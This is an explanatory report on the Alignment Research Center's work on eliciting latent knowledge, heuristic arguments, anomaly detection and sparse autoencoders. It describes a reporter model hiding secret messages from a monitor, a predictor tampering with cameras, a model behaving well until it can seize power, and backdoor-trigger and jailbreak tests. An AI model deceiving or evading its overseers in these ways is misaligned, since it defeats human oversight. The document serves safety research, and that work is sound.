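### Builders and breakers

They rejected it so quickly because ARC's researchers treat the search for an algorithm as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a situation in which the proposal might fail, including how the predictor works inside and which bad reporter the training would produce. Unless the builder can show that this situation is inconsistent or implausible, the builder needs a new proposal.

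In the breaker's standard test case, the predictor and the person each use a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, but the two nets contain different variables. Christiano and colleagues expected real predictors to be much messier, but they saw no reason why a sound method should fail on one this tidy.

In one of several rounds of the game in the 2021 report, the builder asks a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people and then record what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer checks only for numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer will make errors. The breaker replies with a better simulator that checks for all 100. Its answers match the operator's records, but it would still miss an attack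 that relied on physics no human knows.

The builder might instead penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas a translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But the dictionary gets longer as those concepts diverge. If the predictor models the world as atoms or fields, the entry for "a person is in the room" could become longer than the entire model of a human.

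A cleverer penalty relies on the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor has to compute whether a theft occurs before it can produce the footage, so an honest reporter could stop reading the computation earlier than a human simulator, which needs the footage. The breaker's counterexample is a careful thief who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. The thief's control of the camera settles what people will believe before it is settled whether the theft will happen, so the human simulator can answer before the honest reporter.

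Christiano and colleagues defended this pessimism by arguing that a method that works for today's systems may break down soon after AI outsmarts people, with little warning and no time to find another. Working on paper also lets researchers consider many ideas quickly. The Alignment Research Center admits on its website that this approach may lead it to completely miss strategies that depend on some helpful structure in real models.

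Criticism is therefore part of ARC's agenda, and most of it comes from ARC's own researchers, who expect to discard nearly everything they propose. An outsider would have to show that the whole search was hopeless, or that the worst case was the wrong thing to study, to threaten the agenda itself, because the researchers routinely find flaws in individual algorithms themselves.

### What the public proposed

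In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to play the "builder", who proposes strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and offered prizes of up to $50,000. ARC explained in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it had explored only a small fraction of the possible strategies and that attempting the problem was a good way to learn how its researchers think. A proposal could win a prize without solving ELK if it forced the "breaker", who looks for ways a strategy could fail, to come up with something new.

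The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already engaged with outsiders on the subject, publishing counterexamples to ideas from several people, including John Maxwell, who later won a prize. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round of the contest and awarded $70,000 to eight of them.

The Alignment Research Center's ELK contest received 197 proposals. Going by the figures in the center's *ELK prize results*, the main prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won the $50,000 on offer.

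The most popular winning idea was to reward a reporter for giving answers that were useful to another AI. Fifteen individuals proposed it, as did a team of three that included Victoria Krakovna, the impact-measures researcher. In the most common version, a second network guesses the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. Honest answers should be more useful for this than a human simulator's, because they contain information about the hidden theft, while a human simulator's answers contain only what is visible in the footage.

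The breaker replies that the reporter can pass secret messages, either by encoding information in its choice of words or by giving arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check, following a code that the second network learns to read. Proposals that this defeated received only an honourable mention. Better ones restricted the reporter to a few possible answers and required those answers to be consistent with one another. To defeat these, the breaker had to assume that some facts are unconnected to anything else, such as events on the dark side of the moon, so that the reporter could give any answer about them without contradicting itself. ARC considered this assumption substantially more pessimistic, so it paid these entrants a prize.

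The table lists the other main types of winning proposal. Sam Marks suggested the first.

| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise answers that change a lot when the world changes little | If a thief raises a fake screen faster and faster, the human simulator suddenly changes its answer when the screen becomes too quick to see | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change with a large effect |
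| Let the reporter read only a few activations | The true state of the vault and the footage may be stored in different places | It may take fewer activations to tell what people will believe than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | Compression may throw away the details needed to imitate a person | The best way to compress the state may be to use a human simulator |
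| Change one of the answers by altering the predictor's state, then check that the other answers still make sense | A translator's answers should respond as causes and effects do | The reporter may notice the alteration and simulate what a person would expect to follow |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Honesty may be easiest at the start, and each update is small | A stronger predictor may add an entirely different way of modelling the world |

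The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, though few of the approaches were new to it. None of the groups of winning entries that ARC described involves explaining why a predictor behaves as it does, but such explanations became ARC's main subject that year.

ARC may still have learned something from the contest's repeated results. In one entry after another, the breaker won by disguising a human simulator so that it passed the new test, usually on the assumption that simulating a person was much easier than translating. ARC had already worked through a series of penalties on the reporter's training in the 2021 report, with the same result, but a researcher could reasonably conclude from the contest entries that adding such penalties was a poor approach.

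### Estimates that can change

Heuristic arguments start from the mathematical problem that many precise questions are extremely hard to settle by proof, even though people can make good guesses about the answers. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) set out to describe the rules behind such guesses.

The main rule concerns two uncertain quantities, X and Y. Unless somebody has pointed out a connection between them, estimate the average of their product by multiplying their averages:

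E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]

A small example shows how this works and how it can fail. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be independent random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Let A = x₁ AND x₂, so that A is 1 only if both bits are 1, and let B = x₁ AND x₃. Then A and B are each 1 with probability 1/4. If they were independent, both would be 1 with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But they share x₁, so both are 1 exactly when all three bits are 1, which has probability 1/8.

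The missing piece is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities tend to rise and fall together:

Cov(A, B) = E[AB] − E[A] × E[B] = 1/8 − 1/16 = 1/16

Adding the covariance to the original estimate gives 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, the correct answer. In a case this small, calculating the covariance takes as much work as finding the answer directly. In a circuit with millions of parts, nobody can track every connection, so an estimator would include the few that someone has pointed out and treat the rest as absent.

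Christiano and colleagues give a slightly larger example, a circuit with three input bits. Treating every part as independent gives an estimate of 30/64, or about 47%, for the probability that the circuit outputs 1. The true probability is 25%, and the estimate is wrong because the two parts feeding the output share an input.

Number theorists have long used similar arguments. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the primality of x and x + 2 were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of "twin primes" below N, and infinitely many altogether. Known connections between the two raise the estimate by about 30%. For example, if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but mathematicians would be astonished if there weren't.

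The same argument predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, which is impossible because one number in each pair is even. So a heuristic argument can produce an estimate of 100% and still be wrong. Fermat's last theorem provides a subtler case. A simple heuristic argument predicts that a³ + b³ = c³ almost certainly has whole-number solutions, but it has none. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. No small solution exists, so the estimate falls from 100% to 0%.

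For fourth powers, the first estimate is a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Checking one small case lowers it to 2.3%, and noticing that any solution can be scaled up to give others lowers it to 1.4%. Two further corrections raise it to 1.7% and then 2.2%. There is again no solution, so even sound considerations can move an estimate the wrong way.

### What ARC wanted to build

Mathematicians make these judgements informally, and Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that would make them mechanically. They called it a heuristic estimator. It would take a quantity and any number of arguments about it and always return a best guess, whereas a proof checker returns no verdict until it accepts a proof. The estimator would start with a default guess and revise it as people supplied arguments.

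The Alignment Research Center listed six properties that a program for estimating quantities from heuristic arguments should have. Its estimate for a fixed number should be that number, and its estimate for a sum should be the sum of its estimates. Its estimates should be consistent with proofs, and should not change with irrelevant arguments or with the order or repetition of relevant ones. It should also treat quantities as independent unless it has a reason not to. The center knew of no program that met all six conditions.

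Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, carries selected covariances and more complicated correlations through a calculation step by step and treats the others as zero. This sometimes gives impossible answers. For example, suppose five quantities each have a variance of 1 and each neighbouring pair has a covariance of 0.9. Setting the other covariances to zero gives the first minus the second plus the third minus the fourth plus the fifth a variance of 5 − 2 × 4 × 0.9 = −2.2. A variance measures spread, so it can't be negative. A more sensible guess is that the covariance fades gradually with distance, which gives about 1. Christiano and colleagues could do this for simple chains but didn't know how to do it in general.

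Selective evidence could also distort a heuristic estimate. If a sum has many unknown terms, each either +1 or −1, someone who reveals only the positive terms can keep raising the estimate without saying anything false. Christiano and colleagues hoped that this would cause serious trouble only for badly behaved quantities, and wrote that if the problem arose everywhere, it would call the entire project into question.

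The Alignment Research Center thought heuristic arguments might be easier than the alternatives. Engineers mostly learn about a neural network by running it on examples, which reveals little about very rare failures or unfamiliar situations. Formal proof requires certainty, and even a simple fact about a network may have no short proof. Interpretability researchers usually look for explanations that a person can understand, but a network may work in ways that nobody can. A formal heuristic argument could allow for uncertainty and wouldn't have to make sense to a human, because a machine would evaluate it.

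### The normal reason for seeing a diamond

The Alignment Research Center post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano wrote in November 2022, connects this mathematics with the vault. Mechanistic anomaly detection means trying to notice when a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason, even if the input looks ordinary.

Researchers would start with many cases in which the diamond stayed in the vault. The predictor's output has regularities in these cases, such as several cameras showing the same object from different angles, frame after frame. The researchers would then find an explanation for these regularities in the predictor's own workings. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. When a new plan leads to footage of a diamond, they would test whether the same explanation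 covers it. If a thief has swapped in a fake between two frames, the explanation doesn't cover the footage, because the footage is steady for some reason other than the atoms staying in place.

At least in principle, this avoids the choice between translator and simulator, because nobody has to train a network to answer a question about the diamond. It requires only a set of normal cases and a program that can check whether a new case has the same explanation or is an anomaly. Filan (2023), who interviewed Mark Xu about the research on AXRP, described heuristic reasoning as a way to define these anomalies mathematically.

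In practice a behaviour will have several explanations, and some of the normal cases may have bad ones. The Alignment Research Center proposed choosing a small number, ε, larger than the share of cases that could be due to tampering. A set of explanations counts as plausibly good if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour in the normal cases. The program then accepts a new case only if every plausibly good set explains it.

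In an invented example, the diamond appears safe in the normal cases for one of three reasons: nobody tried to steal it (90% of cases), the vault stopped a thief (9.9%), or tampering went undetected (0.1%). With ε at 0.5%, a plausibly good set must account for at least 99.5% of cases, so it must include both innocent reasons but can leave out tampering. The program then accepts a new plan that stops a thief and flags one that tampers with the camera.

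Now suppose the vault stopped a thief in only 0.3% of the normal cases and nobody attempted a theft in 99.6%. The absence of thieves is now enough by itself to form a plausibly good set. The program flags a clever new defence as well as the tampering, because it can't distinguish good surprises from bad ones.

Christiano had discussed this problem in his post, under the heading "Sometimes we want to do things for unusual reasons". In the first comment on the post on the Alignment Forum, Vaniver said they thought the typical important case would look like this. If so, the problem can't be put off as a special case, because people want powerful AI largely for solutions they haven't thought of.

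ARC's idea for a remedy was to use two sensors. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in front of a camera. If nobody tries to steal it, or the vault stops a thief, both readings look normal because the diamond is safe. If a thief tampers with both sensors, the readings still look normal but don't share that cause. A program could therefore look for a common cause in the explanations of the two readings. ARC had mostly set this aside until it knew more about what an explanation was.

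The method might also catch an AI system that behaves well in training and betrays its operators later, if the betrayal comes from a different internal process. Researchers could test it before such a system exists by training a model to misbehave whenever its input contains a hidden trigger, then checking whether a detector notices. Johnston (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors on models deliberately made to behave unusually. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. These detectors didn't use the formal explanations ARC hoped for, so the result is better evidence of the task's difficulty than of the merits of ARC's approach.

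### Why ARC changed course

Christiano briefly described the change at the end of his November 2022 post. The 2021 report had already named a top candidate for solving ELK, an approach that involved examining the "reasons" for consistency. Over the following year, the Alignment Research Center "shifted to focusing almost entirely" on this approach. By then, about a third of its research went into defining explanations and another third into using them to detect anomalies. It still had to work out how to find explanations.

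This account makes it very unlikely that the contest caused the shift. ARC already had its favourite approach in December 2021, before anyone had entered. The entries might have made ARC more confident in that choice, because nearly 200 attempts had produced no obviously better one. But Christiano doesn't say so, and he describes the post as joint work with Xu without mentioning any contest entry.

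Christiano and colleagues did credit outsiders with related ideas and methods, but these were not criticisms of ARC's earlier work. They stressed that they hadn't invented the presumption of independence, which the mathematician Terence Tao had stated in almost the same form in a 2012 blog post about another unsolved problem. They were proposing only to turn it into a formal system. In his November post, Christiano also named causal scrubbing as a possible substitute for heuristic arguments. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, developed it as a way of testing explanations of neural networks.

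Christiano's interest in the subject also predated ELK. The 2022 paper cites his 2014 work on probabilistic inference and mathematics. The new direction may have appealed to him partly because he had thought about similar questions before, though he doesn't give this as a reason.

Private influence is harder to rule out. The acknowledgments in the 2021 report list Buck Shlegeris, Jon Uesato, Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky for discussions and comments, and Shulman and Karnofsky were also among the contest's winners. If either of them influenced ARC's choice of approach, it could have happened in a conversation months before the contest, and the published documents wouldn't show it.

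On balance the shift looks like a narrowing, because ARC concentrated on one of the routes to ELK that it had already proposed. ARC later said it was no longer pursuing most of its 2021 approaches, but it had published most of them together with counterexamples that defeated them. One exception was penalising a reporter's computing time, which Christiano and colleagues thought much more promising than their other penalties and left open for further research. ARC chose to give up ideas like that, probably more because the new approach was attractive than because of any decisive objection.

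The change also made the agenda harder to judge by its original standard. In 2021 ARC had hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards solving ELK or towards understanding clearly why it was hard. A year later it had a more precise idea of what it was missing, a definition of "explanation", but it didn't know whether a suitable definition existed or whether anyone could find such explanations in a large network. Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding them would prove impossible. He didn't see that as a reason to go back to other approaches to ELK, because they might well fail for the same reason.

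## How has the Alignment Research Center answered critics of heuristic arguments?

ARC spent much of 2023 working out which properties a heuristic estimator should satisfy. In 2024 it paid more attention to possible uses, such as estimating how often a model will produce an output so rare that it may never appear in testing. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compared methods for this on small language models. The method inspired by heuristic arguments beat plain sampling, which runs a model on random inputs and counts the results, but not methods that search for inputs likely to trigger the rare output.

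In October 2024 Hilton published the bird's-eye view of the agenda, with a diagram that showed heuristic explanations supporting everything else ARC hoped to do. Two detailed critiques followed, one in the comments and one from a researcher who had just left ARC.

### Too much weight on one idea

Dmitry Vaintrob, who came to the subject from mathematics, liked ARC's work on independence but thought the diagram relied on it for too much. He compared ARC's plan with Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from cellular automata, grids of cells that change by simple rules. Putting cellular automata at the root of a diagram of physics is a much stronger claim than saying they are interesting. Similarly, knowing which parts of a network can be treated as independent may be useful, but it is a further claim that this knowledge will show which of two explanations is better, and another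 that it will help detect abnormal behaviour. Vaintrob saw only loose arguments connecting these claims.

He also wanted more work on real networks. For instance, an image network must somehow represent the random texture of a cat's fur, and ARC had no guess about which independence assumption would suit that texture.

In his reply, Hilton ranked ARC's commitments by how firmly he held them. He was comfortable defending the view that explanations should be mathematical rather than verbal, because an advanced system may use concepts that people have no words for. He considered basing explanations on independence a reasonable best guess that ARC should be willing to abandon. He thought the detailed lists of required properties, like the six in the 2022 paper, were probably too specific and that ARC had spent too long on them.

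That was a real concession, though Hilton said ARC had already been moving in that direction. Hilton and Vaintrob still disagreed about ARC's practice of planning for the worst case. Vaintrob argued that a theory needn't avoid assumptions altogether, because the most useful assumptions in physics still hold after small changes to a system and fail noticeably after large ones. A theory built on such assumptions could be simpler without being fragile.

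### A former colleague's objections

David Matolcsi worked as a theoretical researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025. He left because he had become very sceptical of the agenda, and a few months later he published a series of posts explaining why. ARC supported him in writing the posts and announced them on its blog. Many of the obstacles he described had come up in the team's own discussions, so much of his critique originated inside ARC. He also warned that he had never fully understood how Christiano and Xu saw the agenda.

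His argument about finding explanations starts with what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, which is that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation that, in the right formal language, is not much longer than the fact itself. Matolcsi thought this was plausible but doubtful. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the Hadamard conjecture, a fairly simple statement about grids of 1s and −1s, but ARC had looked for a simple argument for it and found none.

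Even if the principle holds in mathematics, some of a network's behavior has no explanation inside the network. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president. The model has learned only that the two words go together, and the causes of his election lie outside it. Matolcsi called this an empirical regularity and thought an explanation should take it as given.

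Someone still has to decide which facts an explanation may accept without explaining them. If a model behaves well in every test, and the explanation accepts this as one more regularity in the training data, it will fail to reveal a model that behaves well only while it waits for a chance to seize power.

ARC hoped to avoid setting a cutoff for what needed explaining. It would train an explanation alongside the model, using a fixed computing budget and a score that rewarded explaining important things. With luck, the search would cover everything that could hide deception before the budget ran out.

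Matolcsi gave an example of how this could go wrong, in which a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but has never connected the two. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately, so the score would reward the search for finding it. The search would then be doing physics that the model had never done. This could take any amount of computing and might use up the budget before the search got to deception.

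To prevent this, the score would have to count only explanations that the model knows. Matolcsi doubted that this requirement could be made precise. ARC was then studying tiny networks trained to find the second-largest number in a list, and he thought it made no sense to ask what such a network understands.

Explanations that appeal to goals raised a similar problem. People explain why a shop has food on its shelves by saying that the staff are competent and that stocking the shelves is their job. An explanation of why the vault's cameras show a diamond may also need to appeal to goals. But "the system is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" is true both of a system that guards the diamond and of one that tampers with the cameras.

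Matolcsi put the chance that ARC's ambitious plan would work at about 0%, while his colleagues, as he recalled, usually said 10–20%. He compared the work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another planned the road in New York.

### The first replies

One defender of the agenda argued in the comments that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. Nobody specifies which facts a language model should memorise and which it should derive from something deeper, because training settles this by reducing the model's errors. With a good enough score for explanations, ARC's search might likewise leave a fact unexplained only where the model had memorised it. Matolcsi was unconvinced because ordinary training only has to make the model predict well. ARC's search would have to uncover scheming even when doing so didn't improve predictions,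 yet ignore countless other facts that didn't improve them either.

A researcher at ARC defended the work without defending the whole plan. In the researcher's personal view, the best reason for the research was an intermediate goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. Such a framework would probably be useful for something, just as a complete human account of a network would be. On this view, detecting anomalies and estimating rare failures were test cases that ARC could revise.

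The agenda has several possible uses, so an objection to one leaves the others standing. That makes the agenda harder to refute, but it also means there is little indication of when ARC should give up. Matolcsi replied that even the intermediate goal would require a way to handle empirical regularities. After thinking about it and talking to others, the researcher said Matolcsi was "basically right" about any realistic application, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. The researcher still expected empirical regularities to become easier to handle once ARC had a working notion of explanation, but now thought it worth working on both problems in parallel to some extent.

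This exchange is unusually good evidence that criticism changed a researcher's mind, because he or she recorded the change at the time and gave the critic's reason for it. It is weaker evidence that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) changed its work. More than a year later, ARC acknowledged in an overview that it had spent very little time thinking concretely about real data.

### Beating random sampling

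Meanwhile, ARC had narrowed its goal to estimating a network's behaviour better than random sampling can, a change it described in *Competing with sampling* (2025).

Sampling is a poor way to estimate the probability of rare disasters. Suppose a program classifies an action as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds once in a million cases. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating that by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who understood the program's structure could estimate each condition's probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

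ARC calls its general conjecture the matching sampling principle. It concerns a network M with parameters θ, which takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x. For a given context, let μ(c) be the network's average output over all x and σ²(c) the variance of that output. The principle holds that for every type of network there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π no longer than roughly θ itself, such that for any tolerance ε:

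1. G takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Averaged over contexts, (G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))² ≤ ε² × σ²(c).
3. G is mechanistic.

The second condition requires G's error to be no larger than the error from sampling with 1/ε² runs. If ε is 0.01, for example, G gets as much time as 10,000 runs take and must be at least as accurate as their average. The context keeps π from simply containing the answer, because π has no room for the answers to every possible context.

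ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator must never rely on unchecked cases resembling checked ones. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs checked. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would use 1 for those 100 inputs and keep the estimate of 0 for the rest until an explanation justified changing it.

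ARC uses the example of a circuit with 100 input bits to show the different roles of explanation and calculation. A simple argument gives an estimate that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, and sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the explanation includes this fact, the estimator can run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer. The explanation doesn't have to include a reason for the 49% figure, because it is due only to chance.

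An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC also proposed a stronger version of the principle, in which a second program tracks the network's training and builds the explanation as it goes, taking about as long as the training. This would roughly double the computation required, which ARC considered well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

### Results on random and trained networks

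By the end of 2025, ARC had reported estimators that could compete with sampling on several problems involving random numbers. The following May it published a stronger result for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer feeds the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives algorithms and proofs for untrained networks, whose weights are still random.

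The method refines cumulant propagation, a technique from ARC's 2022 paper. For a network of width n, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and the best new algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms beat sampling on networks with 4 hidden layers of width 256, across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They often took longer to run, however, because the researchers had not seriously tried to optimise them for real hardware.

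Trained networks have proved much harder than random ones. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. The table compares ARC's progress on random and trained systems.

| Problem | Random or trained? | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random point lies on the correct side of many random planes | Random | Competes with sampling |
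| Chance that a random input satisfies a random logical formula | Random | Competes with sampling |
| Average output of a wide MLP | Random | Beats sampling |
| Average output of a two-layer MLP with a very wide hidden layer | Second layer trained | Partly solved in 2025 |
| AlgZoo networks | Trained | Largest that ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that its method for random networks will need advice about which unusual correlations training has created. In ARC's 2026 overview, a researcher writing in a personal capacity acknowledged that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and wrote that "continued failure will be a huge red flag."

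### Does the new target answer the critics?

The target partly answers Vaintrob's criticism, because ARC can now test an idea about explanation by comparing an estimator with sampling, and an estimator can pass without relying on independence. But ARC's best result is for networks whose weights were drawn independently at random, where independence assumptions should work well, so it provides little evidence about the cat's fur example.

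Matolcsi anticipated part of ARC's answer to his objections. Before he left, ARC was already trying to calculate the accuracy of small networks on algorithmic tasks and checking the results by sampling. He feared that ARC would avoid dealing with empirical regularities this way, since such tasks involve no real-world data. He also said he would be impressed by a single method that could explain several networks doing different algorithmic tasks, but the published results fall well short of that.

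In 2026 Christiano, by then back at ARC, replied to Matolcsi point by point. ARC's explanations could no longer take any facts about a purely computational system as given. ARC had once been willing to accept, for example, that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Now it expected to work out how much losing a queen reduces a program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing a set of games.

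Christiano also thought ARC could avoid dividing a budget among competing explanations by using a single explanation about as large as the network. The estimator would work out any unstructured details by running longer on a question, as it does in the circuit with 10 relevant bits.

Facts about the outside world would still need to be learned from data, but he proposed preferring the simplest ones. It is a simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", but the claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so a preference for simple facts would rule out accepting it without an explanation.

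This position is much clearer than the one Matolcsi attacked, and it addresses his main argument directly. Christiano acknowledged that it makes the agenda look much more ambitious, because ARC must now explain everything a network has learned. Matolcsi thanked him but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

Neither critic seems to have caused ARC to change its target. ARC was already comparing its methods with sampling before Hilton's overview appeared and Vaintrob commented on it. A summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* traces the matching sampling principle to that earlier research. ARC said it changed its target because it needed a benchmark, having previously had no way to tell when an estimate was good enough. The critics may have made that need more obvious, but ARC doesn't credit them with doing so.

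### Christiano's return

Christiano left ARC in April 2024 and returned as executive director in the summer of 2026. He had contributed to the MLP result before returning, and planned to spend his first six months as director mainly on advancing the research.

He described the agenda as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considered very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so if training can produce a behaviour, a similar process can find its explanation. He thought this had a less than even chance of being true.

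He put ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%, at the bottom of the range Matolcsi remembered. To succeed, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically, extend the method to models that learn from real data, and answer questions that sampling can't. It would also have to do this before broadly superhuman AI made its researchers' work obsolete. He thought the agenda was still worth pursuing because he saw a 20–30% risk that existing alignment methods would break down before that point, and few other backup plans.

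One commenter on Christiano's announcement also objected that even a complete account of a network's workings wouldn't establish which behaviour people should want, because that depends on people's intentions and circumstances outside the network. Christiano replied that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was starting with questions that have precise definitions. He had ideas about how to refer to things like the diamond itself, beyond the cameras' readings, but called them "far from a complete story". ARC's overview likewise describes the question of what to align a system to as the most neglected part of the agenda, and says that mechanistic anomaly detection, the original link between heuristic arguments and ELK, is mostly on hold.

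Christiano expected that if the agenda was going to fail, there was a significant chance the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would find out within 6 to 12 months, or between early and mid-2027. He said explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone. ARC has also started a public contest with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, to improve its estimates for random MLPs. ARC's blog lists no research newer than the 2026 overview, so there is no published evidence yet of whether the second bet is working.

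## What did tests of sparse autoencoders find?

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) hope to break a network's activity into parts that a person can name, whereas ARC wants explanations that a machine can check even if no person could follow them. Anyone with a public model can try SAEs and compare the result with a simpler method, so researchers have run far more experiments on them than on heuristic arguments or impact measures. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies and tried to explain why researchers disagree so much about whether SAEs are useful.

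### From neurons to features

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small public model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers at each layer. A single number, or neuron, can respond to several unrelated concepts, so people often can't interpret it just by collecting the texts that make it large.

The usual explanation is called superposition. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. These directions overlap slightly, which causes little confusion as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

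In an invented example, two neurons represent three concepts. French text has the direction (1, 0), a question has (0, 1) and a threat has (−0.6, −0.8). A text with French at strength 3 and a threat at strength 5 produces the activation 3 × (1, 0) + 5 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (0, −4). The first neuron's activation is 0, the same as for a text with neither French nor a threat.

An SAE tries to undo this mixing. It has an encoder, which estimates how strongly each concept is present, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those estimates:

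z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σⱼ zⱼ

Here x is the activation and z lists the strengths of the SAE's features. W_enc and b_enc are the encoder's weights and offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, b_dec is another offset, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The first part of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to 0, and λ sets the size of the penalty. No one specifies in advance which concepts the features should represent. There are usually many more features than numbers in the activation, and one typical setup for Gemma 2 2B has 73,728 features.

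Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions in the example perfectly. Its encoder uses the same directions as weights, it has no offsets, and λ is 0.1.

| Text | Activation x | Features z (French, question, threat) | Reconstruction x̂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of strength 5 | (−3, −4) | (0, 0, 5) | (−3, −4) | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| French 2, question 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 |
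| French 3, threat 5 | (0, −4) | (0, 0, 3.2) | (−1.92, −2.56) | 5.76 + 0.32 = 6.08 |

The SAE correctly identifies the concepts in the first two texts. In the third, it does not detect the French and gives the threat too low a value. Different encoder weights could correct the errors on this mixture, but no single set of weights works for every mixture of these three concepts. An SAE can therefore represent a text incorrectly even if its dictionary is perfect.

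Many newer SAEs enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest features for each activation, while a BatchTopK SAE limits the total number kept across a batch of activations. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets anything below it to 0. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to rebuild the activation from the first part of its dictionary alone, which encourages general concepts to form there.

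To name a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common. They then test whether a model can use the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature.

### A complete dictionary or a useful tool

The strong hope for SAEs was that they would produce a complete list of a model's true concepts, which people could search for signs of deception. The weak hope was that they would be a partial, approximate tool for suggesting what might be going on inside a model, and that people would check those suggestions by other means.

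By 2025, the hope that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would find a complete set of true concepts already looked doubtful. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind noted that features often make little sense when they are only weakly active. Features can also absorb one another. For instance, an SAE's dog feature might stay inactive when the text mentions a golden retriever, because a more specific feature activates instead. An inactive feature therefore doesn't prove that the concept is absent. The team thought SAEs were clearly far from finding a complete set of true concepts, and wasn't sure that such a set existed.

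A rough approximation might still be good enough to debug a strange failure or notice deception. But the team argued that if SAEs were going to help with such ambitious tasks, they should already let people do something they couldn't easily do before. So it looked for a task whose success anyone could measure without referring to interpretability.

### Detecting harmful requests

The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe can learn to do this from labelled examples, but it may also pick up coincidental patterns in the training data, such as differences in punctuation. A sparse probe uses only a few SAE features, so it has fewer ways to fit such patterns. The team therefore expected sparse probes to work better on unfamiliar kinds of request.

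The training set contained 4,046 examples. Harmful requests came from HarmBench, a collection for testing models' safeguards, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) to some of the harmful requests. It also made some dangerous-looking requests innocent, for example by asking only how many words they contained. The main test used 3,850 examples from other collections, with jailbreaks and innocent rewordings that were not in the training set, such as asking the model only to repeat a text in capital letters.

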